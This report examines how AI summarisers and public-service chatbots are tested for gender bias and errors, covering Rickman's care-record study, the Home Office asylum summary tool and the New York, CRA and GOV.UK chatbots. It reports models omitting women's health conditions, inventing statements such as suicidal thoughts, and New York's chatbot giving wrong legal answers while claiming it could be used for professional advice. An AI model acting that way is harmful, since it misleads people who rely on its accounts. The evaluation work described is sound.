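### What counts as a difference

Suppose a record says that Mrs Khan, 84, lives alone, has heart failure and arthritis, has fallen twice and cannot bathe without help. Her daughter does the shopping. A model summarises this record and a version of it about Mr Khan.

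| | Mr Khan | Mrs Khan |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Mr Khan, 84, has heart failure and arthritis and has fallen twice. He is unable to bathe without help. | Despite health problems, Mrs Khan, 84, lives alone. Her daughter does the shopping. |
| Specific health terms | 3 | 0 |
| Uses of "unable" | 1 | 0 |
| Uses of "despite" | 0 | 1 |
| Sentences rated positive | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The missing illnesses count as a difference between the summaries, but the change from "he" to "she" doesn't, because the tester made it. Both summaries are accurate, so a check for factual errors would pass them, but a reader would probably think Mr Khan needed more help.

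Rickman measured such differences in three ways. For sentiment, software rated how positive or negative each sentence was. Rickman first tried three rating tools on the original records and dropped one because it scored the male and female versions of the same text differently. Its bias would have looked like bias in the summaries. Rickman then used a regression to estimate the gap in sentiment between women's and men's summaries for each model, allowing for summary length and for differences in how bleak people's records were.

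The two remaining tools, SiEBERT and Regard, barely agreed (correlation 0.09), and neither was trained on care records. Their ratings can show that summaries differ, but not how. Rickman therefore also counted terms on four themes, including physical and mental health, and compared the frequency of each word.

### Results by model

| Model | Physical health terms, women / men | Mental health terms, women / men | SiEBERT gap, women minus men | Regard gap, women minus men | Words that differed significantly |
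|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6,735 / 6,734 | 1,608 / 1,704 | 0.009 | −0.004 | 21 |
| T5 | 5,568 / 5,640 | 1,426 / 1,379 | −0.010 | −0.005 | 2 |
| Gemma | 14,391 / 15,065 | 3,351 / 3,623 | 0.042 | 0.007 | 34 |
| Llama 3 | 13,696 / 13,618 | 2,930 / 2,912 | −0.006 | −0.002 | 0 |

Gemma used 4.7% more physical health terms and 8.1% more mental health terms for men. The physical health difference is about one extra term in every five or six summaries, so most pairs of summaries may have differed little, but some differed a lot. In one pair, Gemma listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 for the man but wrote "health complications" for the woman. In another, it described the man as having a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package, and the woman as "independent and able to maintain her personal care".

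The share of sentences that SiEBERT rated as positive was about 4 percentage points higher in Gemma's summaries of women than in its summaries of men. A more positive summary can make someone seem to need less help. Gemma also used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. It used "despite" more for women, often to say that they were coping despite an illness. But it also used "needs" more often for women and "able" more often for men, so the pattern was not uniform.

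The largest difference was in the word "text", which Gemma used 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. Gemma more often began women's summaries with a phrase such as "The text describes". In a short summary, that opening leaves less room to mention illnesses, which may account for part of the gap in health terms. Comparing only the summaries with no length limit would help show how much of the gap this explains.

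Rickman found 18 invented diagnoses across all four models, too few to explain the gap between men's and women's summaries. This suggests that Gemma mostly left out women's conditions rather than adding conditions to men's summaries.

Llama 3 treated men and women equally, but its summaries were not necessarily better. Gemma used more physical health terms for women than Llama 3 used for either gender, perhaps because Gemma's summaries were longer. A council that switched from Gemma to Llama 3 might have removed the gap between men and women but received slightly less information about women's health. A paired test only compares summaries from the same model, so an operator needs to check separately whether they are complete.

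### Why one pair proves little

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two summaries of the same record can differ. Suppose a model mentions the falls in 60% of its summaries, whether the record is about Mr or Mrs Khan. A tester who compares just one summary for each has a 48% chance (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) of finding that only one mentions the falls, even though the model is unbiased.

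*Sex and gender in digital mental health*, an article that discusses Rickman's study, overlooks this when it says that any difference between two summaries "could only reflect the patient’s apparent sex". The article also says Gemma recast women's physical decline as emotional sensitivity and anxiety, but Gemma used more mental health terms for men. BART was the model that used "emotional" significantly more for women (33 times, against 6 for men), but it used "anxious" 30 times for men and once for women.

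With repeated runs, a tester can distinguish a consistent difference from a random one. If the model mentioned the falls in 60% of summaries of Mr Khan and 50% of summaries of Mrs Khan, a tester would need nearly 400 summaries of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. That result would still apply only to the Khans' record, so the tester also needs many different records to learn about a whole service.

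Testers can also measure how often a model changes its answer when the input stays the same. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, call this the noise floor. They cite research on six models in which it ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% of repeated clinical decisions. If swapping gender changes 10% of a model's answers and asking again without the swap also changes 10%, the test has not shown bias.

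Rickman did not report a noise floor, but two results suggest that Gemma's sentiment gap was not due to chance. Llama 3's wording also varied at random, and the same analysis found no gap for it. In an earlier working paper on the study, Rickman (2025) drew 1,000 samples from the 617 records, allowing repeats, and analysed each one. Gemma's gap was statistically significant at the 5% level in 962 samples on Regard and in all 1,000 on SiEBERT. For Llama 3, the gap was significant in 32 samples on Regard and 40 on SiEBERT.

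### Testing thousands of words

If a tester compares the counts of 1,000 individual words at the 5% significance level, about 50 will appear to differ even if the model has no bias. Rickman tested thousands of words and used the Benjamini-Hochberg method to limit these false findings.

The method starts with each word's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the model treated men and women alike. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit, which is 5% multiplied by its rank and divided by the number of tests. It accepts the last word in the ranking whose p-value is within its limit, and every word ranked before it. With 1,000 words, if only one stands out, its p-value must be 0.00005 or less, but if 20 stand out, 0.001 is low enough for all of them. This is meant to ensure that, on average, no more than about 5% of the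 accepted differences are false. Rickman also required each word to pass a regression that allowed for differences between records.

This strictness means some real differences go undetected. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 14% of the time. Rickman points out that if a model describes even one woman as making unwise decisions, but would not describe an identical man that way, the summary could affect how a care professional treats her.

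The correction also doesn't account for the fact that each model summarised each record six times, and those summaries probably had much in common. LSE's press release lists "disabled" first among the words that Gemma used more for men, but the word appeared only 18 times for men and once for women. Three men's records could have produced all 18 uses if the word appeared once in each summary. BART's significant words include "dog" and "land", which probably came from a few people's records rather than a general difference in how BART describes women. The evidence for "unable" and "text" is stronger because those words appeared far more often.

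A permutation test can deal with this. The tester randomly swaps the "male" and "female" labels within each person's pair, keeping all six lengths together, and repeats this thousands of times. If the shuffled data rarely produce a gap as large as the real one, chance is unlikely to explain the real gap.

### What the swap establishes

A well-made paired test, run enough times, shows that the changed words caused the difference in the summaries, but not why the model responded to them. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* notes this limit in a similar design. Rickman's study also didn't show that any woman received less care, because no social worker acted on the summaries. A worker who visits Mrs Khan at home may see that she can't bathe alone, though Rickman thinks it optimistic to expect a visit to undo the first impression entirely.

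To measure the effect on decisions, researchers could randomly give each social worker one of the two summaries and ask how urgent the case was and how many hours of care the person needed. If the two groups' answers did not differ, Gemma's bias would be a less serious problem for councils.

Swapping the gender in a record may also make the record unrealistic. One of the records mentions visitors from the army, which is probably less common for women in their eighties than for men. The model may then respond to an unusual combination of details rather than to gender alone. Rickman swapped records in both directions, so both genders had some artificial records, but 59% of the originals were about women. Analysing the two directions separately would show whether the artificial records affected the result.

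Llama 3 prepared the records that Rickman then used to test it, and it may have handled text in its own style more consistently. Repeating the test with another model making the swaps would show whether Llama 3's good result depended on this. The exclusions also matter, because a model could be fair in ordinary cases and still describe domestic violence differently for men and women.

The test also can't detect bias that was already in the social workers' notes, because both versions contain it. *Beyond Time Saved*, a review of AI tools that write clinical notes, cites studies which found that people are more likely to use stigmatising terms in notes about patients from minority backgrounds. The review says the question is whether AI makes such patterns stronger, weaker or different. To answer that for summaries, testers could ask social workers to summarise the same swapped records, much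 as Amsterdam tested its caseworkers alongside its model.

### Newer models and other tasks

Google replied that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma, which was by then in its third, according to Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says*. The results are therefore weak evidence about current models from either company. Even in the older models, bias also depended on the task. Rickman cites other research that found higher gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content.

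There is little evidence on how newer models summarise records about different groups. *LLMs Do Not See Age* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2025) tested three models, including GPT-4.1 Nano, on summaries of biomedical studies. The models preserved information about age less well for studies of adults than for studies of children or older people. But the researchers used different documents for each age group, which may explain some of the difference.

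Most of the newer paired tests examine medical decisions rather than summaries. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) swapped the patient's gender and first name in descriptions of emergency cases. Young and Matthews report that the gender swap changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers across five models. The test also swapped names within the same group, such as Keisha and Aaliyah, which can show how much a supposedly irrelevant change affects the answer.

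In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), adding a demographic label to medical questions changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers, or 20.3%. For some versions of one model, OpenBioLLM, the label changed more than 60% of answers. A model that unstable might also change many answers after a harmless edit, so the 60% figure alone does not measure bias.

Young and Matthews took more care to separate bias from random variation. They tested 17 models on pain cases, changing the patient's race and sex while keeping the rest of the case and the starting point for the model's random choices the same. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their larger study remained statistically significant after correction. They could rule out large differences in how severe the models judged the pain to be, but were less certain about opioid prescribing. Their smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

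The choice of model and settings mattered far more. Depending on that choice, the same white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. These results are encouraging about bias in pain decisions but less so about consistency. They do not settle whether AI summaries of care records are biased, because a model can recommend the same treatment for two people and still describe them differently.

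### What a council would need

A council has the records to run such a test, but needs privacy safeguards. For Rickman's study, this meant removing names and other identifiers, completing a data protection impact assessment, and publishing a privacy notice that let people opt out. The records also had to stay on a secure system with limited computing power, which is partly why Rickman used short passages. The university's ethics committee approved the project in May 2019 and the NHS Confidentiality Advisory Group approved it in June 2020. A council testing its own tool might not need the same approvals.

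Councils can practise testing on synthetic records before using real ones. Rickman published the code as *samrickman/evaluate-llm-gender-bias-ltc*, with about 400 synthetic case notes that gave similar results. NHS England has adapted the method for hospital discharge summaries. Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues released notes on 70 invented patients and built a gender-swap test in *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026), but report no bias results.

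Synthetic notes can be unrealistic. The model that wrote them gave almost every patient a penicillin allergy until the team corrected the instructions. The NHS test also uses language models to judge the summaries, so testers should first check that these models score swapped versions of the same text equally, as Rickman did with the sentiment tools.

The council must also know what it is testing. Rickman could run fixed copies of Gemma and Llama 3, but a council that buys a finished product needs the supplier to disclose the model version, instructions and settings, and to say when they change. LSE said in 2025 that it was unclear which models councils were using. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) names two of the tools available to the public sector, Magic Notes, made by Beam, and Minute, which the government's i.AI team developed for councils. These tools start with a recorded conversation,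 so swapping the gender in a transcript would test the summary but miss any difference in how well the software recognises people's speech.

No council or supplier appears to have published a paired test of its tool. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, studied AI transcription in 17 councils and found that evaluations focused on efficiency rather than the effects on people receiving care. It called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*.

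Rickman recommends that regulators who want fair algorithms require bias measurement for language models used in long-term care. The Department for Education published its guidance for England, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care*, on 20 November 2026. The guidance is non-statutory, so it does not itself create a legal duty to measure bias.

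## Errors in AI notes and summaries used by caseworkers

Someone has to compare a summary with what people actually said to find out whether it is correct, because a paired test does not show this. The Home Office made this comparison in 2024 for a tool that summarises asylum interviews, and specialists rejected 9% of the summaries. After the tool went into general use in 2026, specialists failed 22% of a small sample on first review. Social workers who use AI to write up meetings have described such errors in more detail in interviews, but the interviews can't show how common the errors are.

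### The asylum pilot

The transcript of an asylum interview can be 50 pages or longer. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to summarise it for the caseworker who decides the claim. According to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a 2026 investigation by the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group, the model is GPT-4o.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week phases in the same two offices, which the department chose because they were available. In the first phase, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 did not. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Reviewing transcripts took an average of 23 minutes (32%) less with the tool, which implies about 49 minutes rather than 72. The figures rely on caseworkers' own reports, and the department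 does not say how it decided who would get the tool.

Reviewers also checked a sample of decisions from both groups. They upheld a similar proportion in each and linked none of the faulty decisions to the tool. The department concluded that the tool "did not impact on decision quality", but did not publish the sample size.

### What removing the bad summaries did

Technical specialists reviewed all the summaries before caseworkers saw any, and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had missing information. The cases whose summaries were removed went ahead without AI.

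The saving of 23 minutes therefore applies only to cases with a summary that passed. If caseworkers saved no time on the other cases, the average saving was about 21 minutes. To judge a summary, a specialist has to know what is in the transcript, which took unaided caseworkers about 72 minutes to review. The department did not report how long specialists spent on each summary, but if it was more than 21 minutes, the pilot used more staff time than it saved.

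Removing the bad summaries may also have made the comparison unfair. If long or confused interviews tend to produce bad summaries, the cases left in the test group were easier than average, and caseworkers would have finished them faster even without AI.

The effect on the quality finding is more serious. The caseworkers used only summaries that a specialist had approved, so the pilot did not test how they would respond to a bad one. In general use, specialists do not screen every summary first.

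Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, notes that ministers say the tool saves 23 minutes and that caseworkers still read all the evidence, but the time saved was time spent reviewing the transcript. Both claims could be true if the summary mainly helps caseworkers return to an interview they have already read, and some users did describe it as a refresher. The evaluation did not measure how much of each transcript caseworkers read.

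The Open Rights Group misreads one of the pilot's figures when it says 23% of caseworkers were not fully confident in the summaries. That percentage appears to come from a survey that only 26 people answered, so it represents about six of them.

### Results after the rollout

The tool became operational on 27 April 2026. By the end of July, specialists had checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 failed. Summaries that failed or raised a concern went to a second review, where 30 of the 56 summaries checked failed. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that campaigners concluded 22% of the sample failed the first review and 15% the second, both "significantly higher" than the pilot's 9%.

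The rates are not directly comparable, because the department changed the standard. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. Under the new marking form, a summary fails if specialists judge it unhelpful for getting to know the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. The form also scores relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts. But Illingworth points out that a summary cannot fail because of a low relevance score. Some summaries that passed in 2026 might therefore have failed in 2024.

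Specialists did not recheck the summaries that had passed cleanly, so the second review could correct a wrong fail but not a wrong pass. If the second reviewers were right, 15% is a minimum for the sample. With only 203 summaries, sampling error alone means the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 20%.

The campaigners also object that specialists checked only 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 summaries. The estimate is rough, since it assumes four months of use when the tool had been running for about three. The percentage also matters little for measuring the error rate, because precision depends mainly on the number of summaries checked rather than their share of the total. But checking so few does almost nothing to protect individual claimants, because nearly all the faulty summaries still reach a caseworker.

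Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If 15% of summaries are bad, fewer than 50 summaries would be expected to include seven bad ones. Caseworkers are evidently missing most faults or not reporting them.

### What social workers described

Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, say that dozens of English councils are piloting AI tools that record, transcribe and summarise social care meetings. The Ada Lovelace Institute's study of these tools, *Scribe and Prejudice*, draws on 39 interviews. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, said in the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* that most of the interviews were with social workers who had used the tools. The others were with senior council managers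 and experts from industry and universities.

Many of the social workers valued the tools. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, and several felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to type. But even enthusiasts had found errors. One record included signs of suicidal thoughts, which nobody had discussed. Others contained the wrong names. According to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation that summarised the study, the tools also made mistakes in transcribing speech, especially from people with strong accents or dialects.

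Some social workers spent so long checking each line of the AI draft that they saved no time, while others skimmed it for two minutes and pasted it into the council's system. No interviewee reported leaving AI errors in their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues'. The institute may have interviewed more careful social workers, or some interviewees may have missed their own mistakes.

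### Five kinds of failure

These accounts suggest five failure modes, each of which needs a different check.

| Failure | Example | How to find it | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Suicidal thoughts that nobody mentioned | Look for each statement in the recording | Anyone who was at the meeting |
| Omission | Details about pets or the weather crowd out a child's distress at parents' arguments | List the important facts before reading the summary | The person concerned, or a worker who was there |
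| Distortion | Software mishears someone's dialect | Compare the wording with the recording | The speaker |
| Wrong attribution | The wrong person's name appears in a care record | Check who said or did each thing | The people named |
| Missing source | An asylum summary does not say where in the transcript a fact appears | Check for a reference that supports each statement | Any reader |

Invented statements are the easiest errors to check, because a reviewer has something specific to look up. The social worker removed the false reference to suicidal thoughts because they knew what had been said in the conversation. If it had stayed in the record, a manager reading it a month later would have had no reason to doubt it.

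Omissions are hard to spot because they leave no statement in the summary to check against the transcript. If an asylum summary leaves out a second arrest, the claimant is best placed to notice, but never sees the summary. A caseworker can find the omission only by reading the transcript carefully, which makes the summary partly redundant.

Distortion can start before the model writes the summary. If the software transcribes "I can't manage the stairs" as "I can manage the stairs", an accurate summary of the transcript will still be wrong. Testers therefore need the recording, and they should compare error rates between accents. Tone can also distort a record. One social worker said the way her tool referred to children was "horrific".

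The other four failures take longer to find when the tool gives no source for a statement. The Home Office's designers left references out of the pilot version to keep the tool simple. With page numbers, a caseworker could have checked a crucial statement in seconds, provided the tool cited the right page.

### Measuring an error rate

To measure how often summaries are wrong, testers first need a reference standard. Experts listen to the recording and list the facts that a good summary must include, without seeing the AI's version. Testers also have to decide whether to count the statements that are wrong or the summaries that contain an error. If 1% of statements are wrong, and errors are independent, about 18% of summaries with 20 statements will contain at least one error.

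Two raters then compare each summary with the reference standard, without discussing it. Suppose they look for serious errors in 200 invented summaries.

| | Rater B finds a serious error | Rater B finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A finds a serious error | 12 | 11 |
| Rater A finds none | 9 | 168 |

They agree on 180 of the 200, or 90%, which sounds good. But most summaries have no serious error, so the raters would often agree even if they were guessing. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

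kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Rater A flags 11.5% of summaries and rater B flags 10.5%. By chance they would both flag 0.115 × 0.105, or 1.2%, and both pass 0.885 × 0.895, or 79.2%, so chance agreement is 80.4%. They actually agree on 90%, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.804), or about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The raters need clearer definitions, and a third person should settle the 20 disagreements.

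The table also allows a rough estimate of how many faulty summaries both raters missed, if all 32 flagged summaries do contain a serious error. Rater A found 12 of rater B's 21, or 57%. If A found 57% of all the faulty summaries, A's 23 imply a total of about 40, so about eight were missed by both. The true number is probably higher, because an error that one rater overlooks is often hard for the other to see as well.

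Testers must also weigh errors by severity, since a misspelt name is less harmful than a false record of suicidal thoughts. Suppose that in 100 summaries tool A makes 40 minor errors and one serious one, while tool B makes 10 minor errors and three serious ones. Tool B looks much better on a simple count, with 13 errors to tool A's 41. If one serious error counts as much as 15 minor ones, the tools are equal, and if it counts for more, tool A is better. Testers should therefore publish the number of errors at each level of severity, so that readers can apply their own weights.

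### How many summaries to check

Serious errors may be rare, and a small sample can easily miss them. Suppose a department will accept a tool that makes a serious error in 1% of summaries but not one that does so in 3%. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding exactly k faulty summaries in a random sample of n is:

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k summaries from n. To get the chance that a tool passes, testers add up the results for every k up to the limit they allow.

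| Summaries checked | Faulty summaries allowed | Chance that a 3% tool passes | Chance that a 1% tool passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 5% | 37% |
| 203 | 2 | 6% | 67% |
| 303 | 4 | 5% | 81% |

Testing about 300 summaries is enough to reject a tool with a 3% error rate 95% of the time and accept one with a 1% error rate about 80% of the time. With the Home Office's sample of 203, testers who rejected the 3% tool almost as often would wrongly reject the 1% tool a third of the time.

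This assumes that raters find every serious error. If they miss a third, the 3% tool looks like a 2% tool, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to more than 25%. A department that wanted the same assurance for each of five nationalities would also need about 300 summaries for each.

### Would a person have done better?

Defenders of these tools reply that overworked staff make mistakes too. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the CELCIS webinar that his children and families staff had been working nine unpaid hours a week. He believes the AI tool has made their records more detailed and accurate. This is plausible, because people forget things when they write notes from memory at the end of a long day.

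To test this, researchers could record a set of meetings and have a social worker write up each one in the usual way. A second worker would correct an AI draft under the same time pressure. Raters would then compare both final records with the recording. Researchers at the University of Oxford plan a similar study for family doctors. Working groups of doctors and patients will review the recordings and compare the two sets of notes.

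The raters should not know which record came from AI, but the study found that the tools' formal, clinical style is easy to recognise, so someone could first rewrite both records as plain lists of facts. If the AI and human records came from separate meetings, researchers would also need about 770 of each to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% rate of serious error from a 3% rate.

Without an AI summary of an asylum interview, caseworkers would read the transcript, so a test has to compare what they understand with and without the summary. The Home Office could give caseworkers transcripts from past cases, add an unscreened summary to some at random, and ask about the important facts. Some summaries would leave out a fact that ought to affect the decision. If caseworkers with those summaries missed the fact more often than those with only the transcript, the tool would be making their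 work worse, however much time it saved.

The department may know little about how often its staff made mistakes before it introduced AI. *An inspection of asylum casework June to October 2023*, by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, found that the department had sacrificed routine quality checks on interviews and decisions for productivity. Even a fair comparison of error rates would not show that a model used in every case can repeat the same mistake thousands of times, whereas tired caseworkers make different ones.

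### Who is told, and who can correct the record

Asylum claimants can correct the record of their interview, but they can't see or correct the AI summary. In *Asylum*, an answer to an MP in April 2026, the minister Norris (2026) said the department released no details of its processes or tools to claimants. His successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that claimants "are not specifically told" about the use of AI.

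The Home Office relies on caseworkers to protect claimants from errors. In another answer, Norris said they must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Alsherif and Deen (2026) object in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that nobody requires caseworkers to check the summary against its source. Both statements can be true, because a caseworker might read the summary first and then the whole transcript without noticing that they differ.

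Lawyers instructed by the Open Rights Group concluded in March 2026 that the department's use of the tools was probably unlawful. One concern was that data protection law may entitle people to correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data. The lawyers' opinion is not a court ruling, but there is a strong practical case for showing the summaries to claimants, who can spot omissions that nobody else would.

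In social work, people are more likely to know about the tool because it records them. Dumfries and Galloway gives families leaflets about it. But the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees worried about whether children could meaningfully consent, especially children with bad memories of recorded police interviews. Agreeing to a recording doesn't give someone a chance to correct the summary.

Jed Meers of the University of York told the webinar how his team had tested carers' attitudes. They randomly assigned carers in England to read about a care assessment with handwritten notes, an AI summary that a social worker had checked, or an AI summary with no mention of a check. Carers rated the version with no mention of a check much lower on almost every measure of fairness. They rated the checked summary above handwritten notes for transparency but below them for privacy. However, they were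 reacting to a promise that someone would check the summary, and the interviews show that a check can range from two minutes' skimming to an hour's work.

In October 2026 the Open Rights Group called on the Home Office to suspend the asylum tool and another that searches policy documents. It also questioned the promised efficiency gains, because monthly asylum decisions since April were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025. Many things affect that figure, so it does not show that the tools slowed caseworkers down.

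According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the borders inspector has asked the campaigners for more information while choosing what to inspect in 2027. The Home Office says it has committed to publishing updated evaluations. It has no plans for an independent audit because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration", although every asylum caseworker has had the summarisation tool since April.

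## Chatbots that answer questions about public services

Nobody at the public body reads an official chatbot's answer before the person who asked acts on it. A shopkeeper asking about employment law may also have no better source to hand, whereas an asylum caseworker who doubts an AI summary can read the transcript. Operators therefore need to know how often the chatbot is wrong before they release it. Journalists tested New York's chatbot by asking it questions a business owner might ask. Canada's Auditor General gave the tax agency's chatbot a short quiz, and the UK government tested its own chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, stage by stage.

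### New York's business chatbot

New York City launched its chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners understand local rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city said it could give trusted information from more than 2,000 web pages. In March 2024, journalists from The Markup and THE CITY asked it about work, housing and consumer rights. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) describes three of the answers.

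| Question | Chatbot's answer | City rule |
|---|---|---|
| Can a business take its workers' tips? | Yes | No |
| Can a business refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a law of 2020 |
| Can a landlord turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | Yes | No, except in rare circumstances |

The chatbot also got the minimum wage wrong. Engadget's *NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* reports another wrong answer from the chatbot, about whether businesses must tell staff when their schedules change.

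Readers then tried their own questions. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if a landlord failed to make repairs, and the chatbot answered no. The journalists asked the same question twice, in the same words, and got answers very different from the lawyer's. They suspected that the city was changing the software. But a language model's answers also vary at random, and two repeats are too few to tell random variation from a software change. Asking the question 20 times in one afternoon, and another 20 times a week later, might have been enough.

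The journalists chose the questions and reported the failures, so their tests don't give an error rate. They could have written the same article about a chatbot that answered 90% of real questions correctly. But the failures showed that something was badly wrong, because the rules on tips and vouchers are settled and many employers and landlords would want to know them. If the city had tried 50 such questions and compared the chatbot's answers with ones written by its own lawyers, it would probably have found these errors before the launch.

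Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The city added a more prominent warning that the chatbot was a "beta product" whose responses people should not use as legal or professional advice. When the journalists asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes. The city later improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would accept.

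The chatbot stayed online for almost two more years. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and listed its cost of about half a million dollars as a possible saving. A member of his transition team had seen the journalists' reports, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By 4 February the city had taken it down.

### Six questions for Charlie

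The Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, Charlie, was simpler than generative AI, which composes new text, when auditors tested it in 2025. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) describes Charlie as rule-based. For the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), auditors asked it six questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Charlie answered two correctly, while other publicly available AI tools answered five.

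Six questions are too few to measure a chatbot's accuracy precisely. A score of two out of six is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 4% to 78%, at the 95% confidence level. iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025) reports that Charlie had once met a 70% accuracy threshold in the agency's own tests. A chatbot with 70% accuracy would get two or fewer of six questions right about 7% of the time.

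The comparison with other tools is no more reliable. If those tools were right wherever Charlie was, they also correctly answered three questions that Charlie got wrong. But if two equally good chatbots differed on three questions, the same one would be right on all three a quarter of the time by chance.

Charlie might have scored much better on a test with no business tax questions. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts*, Auditor General Karen Hogan told MPs that the agency had given the chatbot only general information about personal income tax, so it struggled with business taxes. The auditors were still right to include those questions, because business owners use the same website. But their report doesn't distinguish wrong answers from failures to answer, even though a wrong answer about business tax is much more dangerous than a reply that the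 chatbot can't help.

The audit's larger test, of the agency's human staff, provides a comparison for Charlie's score. In 167 calls, agents accurately answered 17% of the auditors' general questions about individual taxes, 56% about benefits and 54% about business taxes. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Continuous service improvement at the CRA* reports that its own evaluators reviewed 42,062 general enquiries in 2025 and rated 94% accurate. The agency called the audit's sample small (*Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)*, 2025), but chance can't explain a gap that wide. The auditors' questions may have been harder than the average caller's. The agency's marking was also lenient: one evaluator passed a call after assessing only one of the agent's answers, although the others were wrong. Unusually hard questions or lenient marking can also distort a chatbot's accuracy figure.

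In November 2025 the agency replaced Charlie with a generative version that drew on more than 18,000 web pages. According to iPhone in Canada, the agency reported about 90% accuracy before release but said it could not confirm the real-world figure without reviewing every interaction. It could do so with a random sample instead. If the true figure is near 90%, experts could estimate it to within two percentage points by marking about 900 randomly chosen answers.

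### How GOV.UK Chat finds an answer

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the UK government's website, built GOV.UK Chat to answer only from guidance published on that site. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation.

GDS first prepares the pages by favouring current, authoritative ones, excluding any that contain personal information, and splitting the rest into sections that keep their headings. Without its heading, a paragraph that applies only to people under 18 could look like a rule for everyone.

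When a user asks a question, one safety check can block it as inappropriate. A language model also classifies it, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that guidance can answer. The search software then converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the sections with the most similar lists. This means "Can I get money for my new baby?" can match a page that never uses those words. Another step moves more authoritative types of page up the ranking.

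The model, one of Anthropic's Claude family, receives the top sections with instructions to base its answer only on them and cite them. A second safety check examines the finished answer before the user sees it. This adds to the wait, which averaged 10.7 seconds in testing. GDS would have to redesign some of its checks before it could show the start of an answer while the model was still writing the rest.

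### A test for each stage

A wrong answer can start at any of these steps, and each needs a different fix. GDS therefore tests the components separately as well as the whole system. Its criteria include whether answers follow the retrieved pages, whether the facts are right and complete, and whether the chatbot correctly handles questions outside its scope.

To test retrieval, experts identify the page that answers each of several hundred questions, and testers count how often the search returns that page among the top results. Later steps can't make up for a missing page unless the model detects that it lacks the information. To check whether retrieval caused an error, a tester can give the model the right page and see whether the answer improves.

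A second test checks whether the retrieved text supports each statement in the answer. GDS calls this groundedness. A grounded answer can still be wrong if the retrieved page is outdated, and a correct statement is ungrounded if it comes only from the model's training data.

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guides, tried the released chatbot in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes a tester asking whether capital gains tax was due on a house given to a sister. The chatbot said that no tax would be due, although the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. The search may have found only guidance on gifts between spouses, which are usually exempt, or it may have found the right page and the model misapplied it. LITRG could see only the answer, but GDS could look up which pages the search had returned.

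Testers need to check completeness separately, because an answer can follow the guidance and still omit the condition that decides the case. LITRG told the chatbot about a pension of £33,000 and asked whether to repay a winter heating payment. The chatbot began with a confident "no", which is right only if the person's total taxable income, including anything besides the pension, stays within £35,000. The answer then suggested checking the threshold, so a marker with a list of required facts might pass it, even though it would mislead a reader who stopped at the first sentence.

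A chatbot can be mediocre overall even if each stage works well. Suppose the search finds the right page for 95% of questions, the model follows that page 97% of the time, and 97% of those answers include every necessary condition. Only about 89% of questions would then get a correct and complete answer (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.97).

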